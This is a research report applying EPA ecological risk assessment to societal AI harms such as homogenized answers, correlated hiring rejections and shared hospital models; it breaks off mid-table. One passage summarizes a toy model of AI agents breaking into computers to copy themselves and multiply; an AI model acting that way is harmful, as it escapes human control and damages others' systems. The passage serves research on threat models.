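# Assessing population-level and systemic harms from widely deployed AI with the methods of ecological risk assessment

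## What these harms are and how ecological risk assessment works

Ecological risk assessment is a procedure for estimating how likely a human activity is to harm plants, animals and ecosystems, or whether it is already harming them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it its modern form in the 1990s, for use on pesticides, industrial chemicals, waste sites and whole watersheds. Assessors often want to protect a population, such as the salmon in a river, but much of what they can measure happens to individual animals. Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a similar difficulty, because researchers mostly test AI systems one answer at a time, while some of the harms that worry them would appear only across a whole society.

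Testing a chatbot's answers one at a time can catch harms that pass directly from an answer to its reader, as in one medical case. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He became psychotic and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he read. But when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it listed bromide without a specific health warning. A tester who asked the right question could have found this fault beforehand.

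In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Reading that comparison harms no one. But if hundreds of millions of people drafted their essays and speeches with such help, the variety of metaphors in use might shrink, and no single essay would show it.

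It is still unclear whether it does shrink. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which made the example prominent, presented the sameness of AI answers as a long-term threat to human creativity. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that river dominates but find the wider case unproven. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Part of the measured sameness also arises because all the answers respond to one request. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the similarity score that Jiang and colleagues had counted as convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Above all, nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts, and people may choose the river too.

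### The terms

A population-level harm is a change for the worse in a property of a group, such as its average, spread, size or stability. The change may not be visible in any one member. If people came to use a narrower range of metaphors, for example, the group would lose spread. A systemic harm arises from, or spreads through, the connections between people, institutions and technical systems. Some harms are both, but not all. If a million students each wrote slightly worse because they relied on a chatbot at home, the average quality of their writing would fall without any connection between them. A bank failure that spreads to the bank's creditors is systemic from the start.

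The two harms that matter most here are epistemic degradation and correlated failure. Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share accurate and varied knowledge. Correlated failure means that separate systems or decision-makers fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a hundred lenders each use software that goes badly wrong one day in a hundred. If their programs are unrelated, about one lender is in trouble on an average day, and its customers can go elsewhere. If they all use the same program, each lender fails just as often, but they all fail on the same days.

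Law and policy use a related term, systemic risk, in several senses. In finance it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than of its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) breaks the definition in the European Union's AI Act into three elements. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on a model and the people who use those products. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing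 operations has them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with the support of several dozen governments and international bodies, defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. These include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The report classifies AI help with biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control over AI as a malfunction, whereas the EU's code of practice for model developers lists both as systemic risks. The EU's category depends mainly on what a model can do, while the report's depends mainly on how widely people have adopted AI.

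Hacker and colleagues conclude that under the Act a risk counts as systemic only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. They object that an older or smaller model can also do damage at scale, and that a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, even though its users and faults have not changed. A cheap, dated model built into a thousand products could plausibly cause correlated failures, so a definition tied to the most advanced models fits such harm badly. This report's definition of systemic harm has no capability threshold and includes slow damage. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic papers, found that the large-scale risks they describe tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

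### What a test of one model with one user leaves out

According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses, apart from the setting in which people use the system. Making these tests more realistic would not be enough to detect the harms defined above. Each of the 750 metaphors would pass a test for harmful content, and their sameness appears only when someone pools them. A perfect test of the lenders' software would find a failure rate of 1% whether one lender or all hundred had bought it, because testing the software cannot show how many lenders use it.

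Larger experiments on users have a different problem, because users affect one another. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI much as epidemiologists study air pollution. It separates personal exposure, which comes from a person's own use, from ambient exposure, which reaches people who do not use AI themselves. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an algorithm decide their insurance claim or arrange their news feed. A trial that compares users with non-users therefore compares two exposed groups, and it misses the effects of any exposure they share. Most experiments also give people one task and measure them soon afterwards, which Parikh and colleagues liken to studying diet by measuring a single meal. Companies' usage logs cover longer periods but contain only users, so they offer no unexposed group.

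*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that good results on the usual tests can create a false sense of security and draw attention away from systemic risks. But Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up to a wider social breakdown, and say that methods for detecting or measuring such aggregate effects are lacking. Without such methods, a lack of observed harm is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger.

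The gap matters because so many people use AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. They found that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Use also varies within countries. Parikh and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,163 US adults and found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but 73% of those without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more.

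### How the ecological procedure runs

EPA's *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998) describe a process for evaluating the likelihood that one or more stressors are causing, or may cause, adverse ecological effects. A stressor is anything that can cause such effects, such as a chemical, a warmer river or an introduced species. The guidelines replaced a 1992 framework that EPA had worked through in case studies, public meetings and peer review. They are advice to the agency's own staff and have no legal force. Because they set out principles more than particular tests, it is reasonable to try them on something other than wildlife.

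An assessment has three phases, which one of EPA's examples illustrates. In that example, birds kept dying on golf courses after applications of carbofuran, a highly toxic pesticide.

In **problem formulation**, assessors turn a concern into something they can study. They first decide what to protect, which EPA calls an assessment endpoint. In EPA's review of carbofuran granules, the endpoint was the survival of individual birds. Assessors then draw a conceptual model, a diagram with hypotheses that link the source to the effect. For the golf courses, the hypotheses were that birds die when they eat freshly applied granules, that more pesticide kills more birds, and that birds of prey and scavengers die from eating the carcasses. Finally, assessors plan how to test these links. When EPA reviewed its past assessments, it traced recurring weaknesses to this stage: unclear goals, endpoints that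 were hard to define or measure, and important risks that the assessors had missed.

**Analysis** has two parts. The first describes exposure: where the granules lie, which birds find them, how many they eat and when. The second describes effects, especially how deaths rise with the dose. The two parts inform each other because a poisoned bird exposes the hawk that eats it.

**Risk characterization** combines exposure and effects into an estimate of risk. The assessors also state their confidence, set out the lines of evidence and judge whether the expected change is adverse. EPA holds that it is better to describe a risk in words, with the uncertainties, than to ignore it because it is hard to quantify. Assessors of epistemic degradation will often need to rely on words, because few of the relevant quantities have agreed measures. Assessors can also return to earlier phases, for example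 to redraw the conceptual model after a surprise in the analysis.

EPA's three-phase process separates the roles of risk manager and risk assessor. Risk managers have the authority or ability to act. They set the goals with the assessors' advice, and at the end they decide whether a risk is acceptable, taking cost, law and public opinion into account. Risk assessors do the science in between. The two groups talk at the start to agree on goals, scope and resources, and again when the assessors report. This separation lets politics influence which questions the assessors study without influencing their findings. It is harder to maintain for AI, because the company that develops a model usually holds much of the evidence about it and also decides whether to release it. Legal duties that might separate these roles come up in the later stages of an assessment.

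A prospective assessment predicts the effects of something that has not happened yet, such as the sale of a new chemical. A retrospective assessment tests whether past exposure caused an observed change, such as a decline in amphibians. EPA finds that the two usually go together in places with a long history of disturbance, where the cause of past losses is also the best guide to future ones. AI is in a similar position because, although its history is short, exposure to it is already extensive. A health service choosing a model for all its hospitals needs a prospective assessment, and a retrospective one is needed to test the claim that chatbots have already narrowed public debate.

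Few assessments need the most detailed analysis, so EPA suggests tiers, a planned sequence of increasingly expensive studies. An early tier is a screen, which uses little data, a simple model and a decision rule fixed beforehand to determine whether there is a potential risk. If there is none, work can stop. Later tiers examine what the risk is, where it falls and how large it is. For a model that several hospitals share, a screen might count the hospitals and consider whether patients could go elsewhere if all of them failed at once. A middle tier could check whether the hospitals' errors coincide, and a simulation of a regional outage would come only after that check. In EPA's view, the work is complete when the managers know enough to make a decision they can defend.

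### Society as the population, AI use as the stressor

To apply the procedure to AI, an assessor can treat society, or a part of it such as a country's voters or its hospitals, as the population at risk. The stressor is then some feature of how people use AI, such as the share of health questions that a few similar models answer. "AI" as a whole is too broad a stressor because the same technology helps and harms. Similarly, an ecological stressor that damages one part of an ecosystem may leave another untouched or even benefit it. Parikh and colleagues expect something similar within a single person's exposure, with possible benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes. The analogy is weak in one respect. Unlike birds exposed to carbofuran on a golf course, people choose how much to use AI, and their choices help to set the exposure of everyone around them.

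Another line of research treats the AI systems themselves as the organisms. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) offer a toy theory, not intended for precise prediction, of a population of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. These agents break into computers and use them to set up more agents. All *N* agents work together on each attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds on average κ new agents for every existing one, while a fraction μ of the agents is lost in the same period. The population grows when κ*p*(*N*) is greater than μ. Because cooperation makes *p*(*N*) rise with *N*, a large group can multiply where a small group of equally able agents would die out, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In the mapping used here, by contrast, the population consists of people, and the number of agents matters only as far as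 it changes what people are exposed to.

This report applies the mapping to two cases, one of which is the effect of AI answers on public knowledge. People ask a few similar systems their questions and repeat the answers in conversation, homework and print, so the answers also reach people who didn't ask for them. It is unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad. Bengio and colleagues note that AI makes difficult subjects more accessible, but that it can also introduce subtle errors and tell users what they already believe. Any harm would probably come slowly and be hard to separate from other changes in how people learn.

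The other case is many institutions relying on one model. Hacker and colleagues describe a leading language model whose bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once because all three build on it. Buying different models does not necessarily protect institutions, since models with similar training data or designs can also fail together. Such a harm could occur within a day. Assessors could in principle count the institutions that share a model, whereas they cannot count the spread of an idea in the same way. But they may have no earlier failure of the same kind to learn from.

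## Choosing what to protect and how to define it

An assessment of AI's effects on public knowledge, or on hospitals that share a model, can fail at the start if nobody states exactly what might be harmed, and so can an ecological assessment. Before an ecological assessment begins, the risk managers agree on a management goal, which is the condition they want, such as a restored wetland. Many goals come from statutes and are very broad, such as the US Clean Water Act's goal of "integrity" for the nation's waters. EPA accepts that such goals rarely give an assessor enough guidance, so the assessor has to translate them into assessment endpoints.

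### An entity and an attribute

An endpoint has two parts, an entity and an attribute. The entity is the thing people value, such as a species, a group of species with the same role (fish-eating birds, for example), a habitat, a whole lake or a single place. The attribute is the characteristic of that entity that matters and may be at risk. For the piping plover, a small shorebird, it might be nesting and feeding conditions. Naming only the piping plover would be too vague, because an assessor would not know whether to count nests, weigh chicks or follow the migration.

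An endpoint is also neutral. EPA excludes words such as "protect" and "restore", which express a wish, and words such as "loss" and "increase", which assume a direction. For the goal "maintain the salmon run", an endpoint could be "salmon reproduction", which a study might find has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Some reviewers of the draft guidelines wanted each endpoint to include a limit, such as no more than a 20% reduction in reproduction. Others objected just as strongly, and EPA decided that endpoints need not include one.

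Waquoit Bay, a small estuary on Cape Cod in Massachusetts, shows how assessors can turn a broad goal into specific things to protect. Mats of algae clogged the bay, most of its eelgrass had died and the scallops were gone. Public meetings, the existing aims of local organisations, and state and federal rules together produced a goal of water and habitat good enough to support diverse fish and shellfish. The assessors broke this into ten objectives, such as a scallop population large enough for sport fishing. They then chose eight entities and their attributes, including the area and patch size of the eelgrass beds. Scallops and young fish depend on eelgrass, too much algae kills it, and people who use the bay see plentiful eelgrass as a sign of a healthy bay.

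### Three criteria for choosing

The reasons for choosing eelgrass correspond to the criteria that EPA recommends for any endpoint.

- **Ecological relevance** means that the entity plays an important part in its ecosystem, for example as food or shelter, so that a change in it would bring other changes.
- **Susceptibility** combines sensitivity to the stressor with exposure to it. Salmon eggs are sensitive to fine sediment, which smothers them, but they are susceptible only where sediment reaches them. The effect may also come much later than the exposure. The temperature around marine turtle eggs affects the sex ratio of the hatchlings, but the population shows the consequences only when those turtles breed, years afterwards.
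- **Relevance to management goals** means that the endpoint reflects something people care about, which makes managers more willing to use the results.

EPA considers ecological relevance and susceptibility essential to a scientifically defensible choice of what to protect. Relevance to management goals makes the assessment more likely to influence a decision.

The guidelines illustrate the choice with a lake where someone plans to spray a pesticide to control insects. The pesticide harms midges, small flies at the base of the food web that supports a native fish popular with anglers. An assessor could justify either the midges or the fish as the endpoint on scientific grounds, because both are important to the lake. EPA prefers the fishery because it also matters to the community. The assessment still includes the midges, because the assessor has to work out how their decline would affect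 the fishery.

With this choice, the assessment would report no harm if the midges collapsed but the fishery held steady because the fish could live on other food. EPA notes that a single endpoint can rarely represent a complex ecosystem, and warns against choosing endpoints by public opinion alone. When a critical endpoint is unpopular, the assessor may have to persuade the managers to include it.

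### The endpoint and the measure

A measure of effect is what someone measures to judge a change in the endpoint. Sometimes the two are identical, as when the endpoint is the reproductive success of blue jays and a field team counts eggs and fledglings. More often they differ. EPA's *Generic Ecological Assessment Endpoints (GEAEs) For Ecological Risk Assessment* (2016) gives the example of a chemical spill, where the endpoint is a fish kill in the river and the measure is the concentration that kills half the fish in a laboratory test. Assessors can also use that concentration to estimate the abundance of a fish species or the number of species in the river, but with considerably more uncertainty.

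When assessors cannot measure the endpoint directly, they use a surrogate. Suppose farmers treat seeds with a pesticide and an endangered bird eats seeds. No one should poison that bird to find out how sensitive it is, so assessors test a related seed-eating species with a similar way of life. Tests on an insect-eating bird might show how toxic the pesticide is, but not how much of it a seed-eater swallows. A good surrogate must therefore resemble the endpoint in exposure as well as in sensitivity.

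EPA distinguishes measures of effect, exposure and surroundings. For coho salmon, one possible endpoint is the survival of fry, the young fish. How fry respond to low oxygen is a measure of effect, the oxygen level in the river is a measure of exposure, and the speed of the current is a measure of the surroundings. An endpoint's attribute must be measurable in principle, even if no method for measuring it exists yet. EPA says that having a standard test is not reason enough to choose an endpoint.

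### Generic endpoints and ecosystem services

EPA publishes a list of 15 conventional generic endpoints that assessors can adapt to particular cases. The endpoints for organisms include mass deaths ("kills") and gross deformities. Those for populations are abundance, production and extirpation (the depletion of a local population until it is no longer viable). Those for communities include the number of species and the area of a wetland or coral reef. EPA required each endpoint to be useful in its decisions, practical to estimate and well defined, and most are based on a law or an earlier decision. For example, EPA prohibited the pesticide diazinon on golf courses and sod farms after repeated bird kills, without having to prove that any bird population had shrunk.

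Some of the generic endpoints overlap deliberately. Extirpation is an extreme fall in abundance, but it is a separate endpoint because it ends a fishery altogether and is easier to establish than a fall of some percentage. Kills are also a separate endpoint because they are easy to detect and alarm people, even though they may have no lasting effect on abundance.

To use a generic endpoint, the assessor has to specify where, when and how much. "Kills" might become episodes in which at least ten fish die within a kilometre downstream of a discharge pipe. The assessor must also define the population's boundary. EPA uses the example of the belted kingfisher, which lives across nearly all of North America. A 20-metre stretch of stream may not support even one pair, and the whole continent is far too large, so the kingfishers of one lake or watershed may be a reasonable choice. Unharmed animals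 dilute the effect in a large area, while a severe effect in a small area may seem too minor to act on. Assessors should set the boundary at the start, and EPA warns them not to move it later to get the result they want.

In 2016 EPA added a list of endpoints based on ecosystem services, the outputs of ecosystems that contribute to human well-being. Restated as services, the conventional endpoint "forest production" becomes the mass of timber produced, and a wetland's functions become the flooding it prevents. Such endpoints help a manager answer questions like "What are mayflies good for?", and economists can use them in cost-benefit analysis.

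EPA offers service endpoints as a supplement to conventional ones because service endpoints can mislead on their own. In one case study, a trout population that nobody fished provided no service. It provided some if someone built a road and a car park, and more if anglers ate their catch. A Louisiana swamp provided water treatment worth $215,000 a year while it received untreated effluent, and the value fell to zero when the effluent stopped. A stressor can also improve one service while damaging another. For example, herbicide runoff may clear a lake's water for swimmers but leave fewer fish for anglers.

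### Where "epistemic health" goes wrong

EPA lists common mistakes in choosing endpoints, and each has a counterpart in work on AI. The most common is vagueness. "Ecological integrity", a popular goal, can serve as an endpoint only after someone specifies which entities and attributes represent it in a particular place. For an estuary, that might be the abundance and distribution of eelgrass.

"Epistemic health" has the same fault. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) treats a "healthy information ecosystem" as something to build, which is reasonable for a goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual degradation of the systems that form, check and spread knowledge. This may be a real danger, but nobody could establish whether it had occurred without first deciding whose knowledge to examine, on what subject and against which earlier date.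 The word "erosion" also assumes that a decline has happened. The previous section defined epistemic degradation as a decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share knowledge. This is no better as an endpoint, because "decline" specifies a direction and nobody can measure that ability as a single thing. It needs to be broken into parts, as the assessors at Waquoit Bay did with their goal.

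Risk frameworks for AI often stop just short of defining a usable endpoint. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), the paths to harm end in broad domains, such as "Societal Infrastructure & Institutions". One hazard within that domain is a power grid failure caused by AI, and the harm is disruption from long power cuts. That harm can easily be narrowed to a usable endpoint, such as the households of a region and the hours they spend without electricity.

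*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) starts with measures and proposes five for "epistemic security": the share of widely seen media that carries verifiable proof of origin, how long a community takes to agree whether something is authentic, people's response to fakes in controlled tests, the cost of checking a claim, and how reliably a system traces content to its source. The list is more concrete than most, but it mixes different kinds of measure. Proof of origin describes people's surroundings, as the speed of the current does for salmon, while the response to fakes measures an effect on people. The entity to protect could be a community, a platform or an institution, and a result for one might not hold for the others.

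An endpoint can also be too narrow. Larvae of native freshwater mussels have to attach to the gills of a particular fish species, so managers who restore only the mussels' habitat will lose the mussels if that fish has gone. Similarly, an assessor who checked only the accuracy of an online encyclopaedia might not notice that the volunteers who keep it accurate were leaving until its articles went out of date.

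Another mistake is to pick an entity from the wrong system. A game fish that grows well in reservoirs is a poor endpoint for a new dam on a salmon stream, because it may thrive even as the salmon disappear. A school would make the same mistake if it judged the effect of chatbots by homework marks, which could rise because pupils used chatbots while the pupils' own writing got worse.

Assessors are also tempted to choose endpoints that are easy to measure. The 750 metaphors about time were easy to collect and compare, but their similarity is a property of the models, so it is closer to a measure of exposure, like the concentration of pesticide in a lake. The corresponding endpoint would be the variety of metaphors in what people write, which is much harder to measure.

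### Seven endpoints for AI

The table sets out seven possible endpoints. The first three concern epistemic degradation, and the others concern correlated failure in hiring and in hospitals.

| Entity | Attribute | Possible measure of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research in one discipline | Breadth of its topics | Spread of a sample of each year's papers across a map of topics | Breadth can shrink for good reasons, as when a field settles a question |
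| Adults in a country | Accuracy of their beliefs on a named matter, such as whether antibiotics cure viral infections | The same survey questions, put to a new random sample each year | Works only where the answer is settled |
| Users of one social platform | Time they take to agree whether a widely shared image is genuine | Hours from first posting to a stable majority view | People may agree quickly on the wrong answer |
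| People who apply for several jobs | Share rejected by every employer they apply to | Screening records, linked across employers | A rejection by software may not change who gets work |
| Job seekers in a region | Length of time out of work | Labour-force survey | The state of the economy affects it far more than screening software does |
| Hospitals in a region | Largest number out of service at once | Highest hourly count of closed emergency departments in a year | Years may pass without an event |
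| Emergency patients in the same region | Time from call to treatment | Ambulance and hospital records | Staffing and epidemics change it too |

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure for this endpoint. A language model turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the diameter of the region it covers. Among 41.3 million natural science papers, batches of papers that used AI methods had a median extent 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers.

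The endpoint meets the criteria fairly well. Later research builds on earlier research, scientists increasingly use AI, and funders care about the range of science. But the comparison does not measure the endpoint as the table defines it. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the collection, and they could cluster more tightly than other papers while the literature as a whole grew broader, if they covered subjects nobody had studied before. To measure the endpoint directly, a team would have to sample the entire literature year by year. The collection also goes back to 1980, and most of the AI in it is older than chatbots.

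**Accuracy of beliefs.** The reasoning about the lake supports this endpoint. People care whether their neighbours understand antibiotics, but few would worry about how many independent sources that knowledge rests on. As with the midges, an assessor would still need to study the sources. Susceptibility depends on the subject chosen, so a survey about local history would detect little if few people ask chatbots about it. As with the turtles, effects may also be delayed. If pupils who learn with chatbots come to know less, a survey of adults will not show it until those pupils grow up. An assessor who expected this delay would add an endpoint for school-leavers.

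**Agreement on a platform.** This endpoint takes its attribute, the time to agree, from *The Generative AI Paradox* and adds the missing entity, the platform. The time is easy to record, but faster agreement is desirable only when the agreement is correct. The assessor would also need a second attribute, the share of images on which the final view was right, and someone with the authority to say which images were genuine.

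**Job applicants.** *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that companies whose screening systems share components will accept and reject the same people more often. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on real screening records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them.

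To interpret that figure, the researchers used the rejection rate of each position to calculate what share of people would be rejected everywhere they applied if the decisions about each person were independent. The real share was higher for every number of applications. For a rough sense of the gap, the company's algorithms turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If ten employers each rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten.

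The share fell from 10% among people who applied for four positions to 4% among those who applied for ten, so a comparison between years must hold the number of applications fixed. The endpoint must also be defined as rejection by every employer a person applies to. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so an endpoint defined as rejection by every employer would have found no harm.

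The measure has limits too. Bommasani and colleagues counted "not recommended" as a rejection because they reasoned that with about 2,400 applications per position, nobody would read those the software had turned down. But employers used the scores in different ways. The data come from a single company. Employers would agree to some extent even without shared software, because some applicants suit the work better than others. The researchers cite an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, whose rejections looked independent. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which gave employers less reason to agree.

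The boundary of the population changes the result of an assessment, as it does for kingfishers. US regulators may investigate a hiring procedure if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants, an effect that pooling the positions had diluted.

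Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also raise a more basic objection to the applicants' endpoint, arguing that shared algorithms may not leave more people without work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. With ninety algorithms, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still get no job, because each job may go to someone else. A shared algorithm changes who misses out. They also doubt that passing the first screen is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

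Their argument is strong against the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it concerns a single round of hiring. If one algorithm ranks the same people last in round after round, they could stay out of work for longer even if total unemployment does not change. The table therefore includes how long job seekers spend out of work, which is closer to what people value but much harder to connect to any piece of software. The two endpoints are best used together, with rejections as the early sign and time out of work as the harm.

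**Hospitals.** The goal is less controversial. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms by severity, includes disruption to critical infrastructure in its definition of a harmful AI incident. The attribute has to be the largest number of hospitals out of service at once, because an average would hide the harm, as it would for the hundred lenders that share one program. The boundary should be the distance an ambulance can reasonably drive, because a single hospital cannot show a correlated failure and a national count could hide a region that had lost every emergency department.

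Because such failures are rare, the assessor will need a surrogate, such as the share of test cases on which the hospitals' systems make the same mistake. The rule about seed-eating birds applies to this surrogate too. Two hospitals may run the same model, and their systems may make identical errors, but if only one has staff who can work without the model, an outage will affect them differently. A test of the software alone measures sensitivity to the fault but not how much each hospital depends on the model.

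Patients' time to treatment is the equivalent of an ecosystem service, because it measures what hospitals do for people. If it is the only measure, the same problem arises as with the unfished trout. An emergency department that is half empty on most nights has little effect on the average time to treatment, so a manager who looked only at that average might close it, leaving the region without a spare department when the others fail. Assessors can guard against this by counting the hospitals as well as the patients.

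### Whose values count

A critic might accept all these definitions and still object that the method depends on agreement that does not exist. On this view, most people want salmon in the river but disagree deeply about what a society should believe, how much disagreement is healthy and what employers owe to applicants. Domino and Weedon (2026) make the related argument in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what experts present as objective AI risk results from human choices about what to name and measure. Institutions with their own incentives write the lists of risks, and lists from AI companies can shape which risks the public takes seriously.

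Ecologists can reply that they face the same problem. EPA acknowledges that neither professionals nor the public always agree on which parts of an ecosystem are most valuable. The values behind its endpoints range from the price of timber to the belief that a species should exist even if nobody ever sees it. Assessors propose endpoints, and managers have to agree to them. EPA's *Phases of ERA*, a guide to the stages of an assessment, lists others who may take part, including industrial leaders, environmental groups and landowners. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that rules for AI and knowledge might likewise get their legitimacy more from participation and broad consensus than from developers' orders.

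Neutral wording also helps, because people who disagree about whether research has become too narrow can still agree to measure its breadth. The four-fifths rule is an earlier example of turning a contested social value into a measure.

The reply is less convincing given how ecologists reached their agreements. Most of EPA's generic endpoints rest on statutes and decades of decisions interpreting them. The Clean Water Act protects a "balanced indigenous population" of fish, shellfish and invertebrates, which is not a biological population, and the agency has had to rely on precedent to decide what such phrases mean. But a legislature had already decided that fish deserve protection. No comparable law specifies how varied public knowledge should be, and many people would object to a government that set targets for what its citizens believe. Even the four-fifths rule is less secure than it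 looks. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 US executive order put the legal theory behind it under scrutiny, and that the effect on policy is still unclear.

Another difference from ecological risk assessment is that the people whose beliefs are under assessment are also the public that sets the goal, and AI may already have changed what they want. A public used to narrow or mistaken answers might see nothing to protect. Managers could reduce this problem by recording goals early and consulting people who use AI little, though ambient exposure leaves nobody entirely unaffected.

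People also have claims as individuals that animals in a population usually lack. EPA rejected a proposal to limit its guidelines to populations and larger units, partly because members of endangered species need protection as individuals, so the method allows endpoints for individuals. But it provides no way to decide which individual claims count. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, argues elsewhere that applicants have had a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. The two sides disagree about what is valuable, so more data on rejection rates will not settle the dispute.

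The reply therefore works better in some cases than in others. It works for hospitals, because hardly anyone wants them all to close at once. It works partly for hiring, where legal standards offer a starting point but people dispute both those standards and the value of being considered for a job. It works for the accuracy of beliefs about matters such as antibiotics, where the evidence is settled, but much less well for beliefs about politics. For the variety of opinion in a society, there is no law or consensus to build on, so an assessor should report several endpoints, state which value each one expresses, and leave the choice to a public process that the AI companies do not run.

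## Tracing the route to harm and measuring exposure

An assessor who has settled on an endpoint, such as the accuracy of adults' beliefs about antibiotics, still has to explain how AI use could change it. Ecologists do this during problem formulation by drawing up a conceptual model, which consists of a diagram and a set of risk hypotheses. In EPA's guidelines (Federal Register, 1998), a risk hypothesis is an assumption that the assessor adopts to work out and check its consequences. It can rest on theory, data or a mathematical model.

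In one of EPA's examples, a pesticide kills earthworms. The number of worms measures the pesticide's effect, but the shortage is also a stressor for birds that eat worms, and it may starve their young. An assessor who wants to protect the birds could count only the fledglings, but also measuring the worms, the pesticide in them and the other food available would help explain why the fledglings died.

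EPA advises assessors to start with a broad conceptual model, then drop the implausible routes and record why. The model's diagram can show where data are plentiful or scarce. EPA warns that the conceptual model may be one of the most important sources of uncertainty in an assessment. If the model leaves out a route, measuring the others more precisely will not reveal the omission.

### From an enzyme to a fish population

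Toxicologists use a stricter version of the same idea, called the adverse outcome pathway. It begins with a molecular initiating event, when a chemical first interacts with the organism. It then follows a series of measurable key events to an adverse outcome, a harm that matters to regulators.

Villeneuve, in *Aromatase inhibition leading to reproductive dysfunction*, sets out a pathway for fish that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has endorsed. The standard example is fadrozole, a drug that blocks aromatase, an enzyme that the ovary needs to make the hormone oestradiol. The steps are as follows:

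1. Fadrozole blocks aromatase in a female fish.
2. Her ovaries make less oestradiol.
3. The oestradiol in her blood falls.
4. Her liver makes less vitellogenin, a protein that goes into egg yolk.
5. The vitellogenin in her blood falls.
6. Her developing eggs take up less of it.
7. She lays fewer eggs.
8. The population's growth rate falls.

Researchers can test each of these links separately, with different methods and in different laboratories. The most informative experiments are those in which researchers stop the exposure and track what recovers. When researchers stopped giving fadrozole to fathead minnows, a small freshwater fish, oestradiol production recovered first, then oestradiol in the blood, then vitellogenin, as expected from the pathway. Production rose above that of untreated fish for a time, which suggests that the minnows had been compensating for the drug.

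Villeneuve rates the evidence that each event is essential as strong, moderate or weak. The rating is strong for the blocked enzyme and the fall in oestradiol. It is weak for the eggs' uptake of yolk protein, because some evidence contradicts the claim that this event is essential and no stopping experiment has examined it. Nobody has directly measured the last event, the fall in population growth, which a model estimates from egg counts.

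From this record, a regulator can see which parts of the case rest on experiments and which on a model. Researchers can also reuse links, since a chemical that lowers vitellogenin in some other way joins the same chain partway down. The weak link weakens the case less because, across many experiments, fish with less vitellogenin in their blood also laid fewer eggs. Predictions from models of the chain are still rough, generally coming within one or two orders of magnitude of the measured values.

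### From AI answers to the common record

A pathway for epistemic degradation can have the same form:

model behaviour → use → changed habits → fewer public contributions → thinner common record

The common record here means text that anyone can read, check and correct, such as encyclopaedia articles and answers on public forums. A gardener whose tomato leaves curl might once have searched for the cause, found a forum thread and sometimes answered other people's questions while she was there. Now she might ask a chatbot and get a good answer that nobody else sees. If enough gardeners do the same, the forum receives fewer questions and replies, and the next person who looks there finds less. This could happen even if every chatbot answer were correct, so testing the chatbot's accuracy would not detect it.

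| Link | Risk hypothesis | Evidence | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Different systems give similar answers | Partial: measured for some prompts, without human answers for comparison | Put the same open questions to people and to models |
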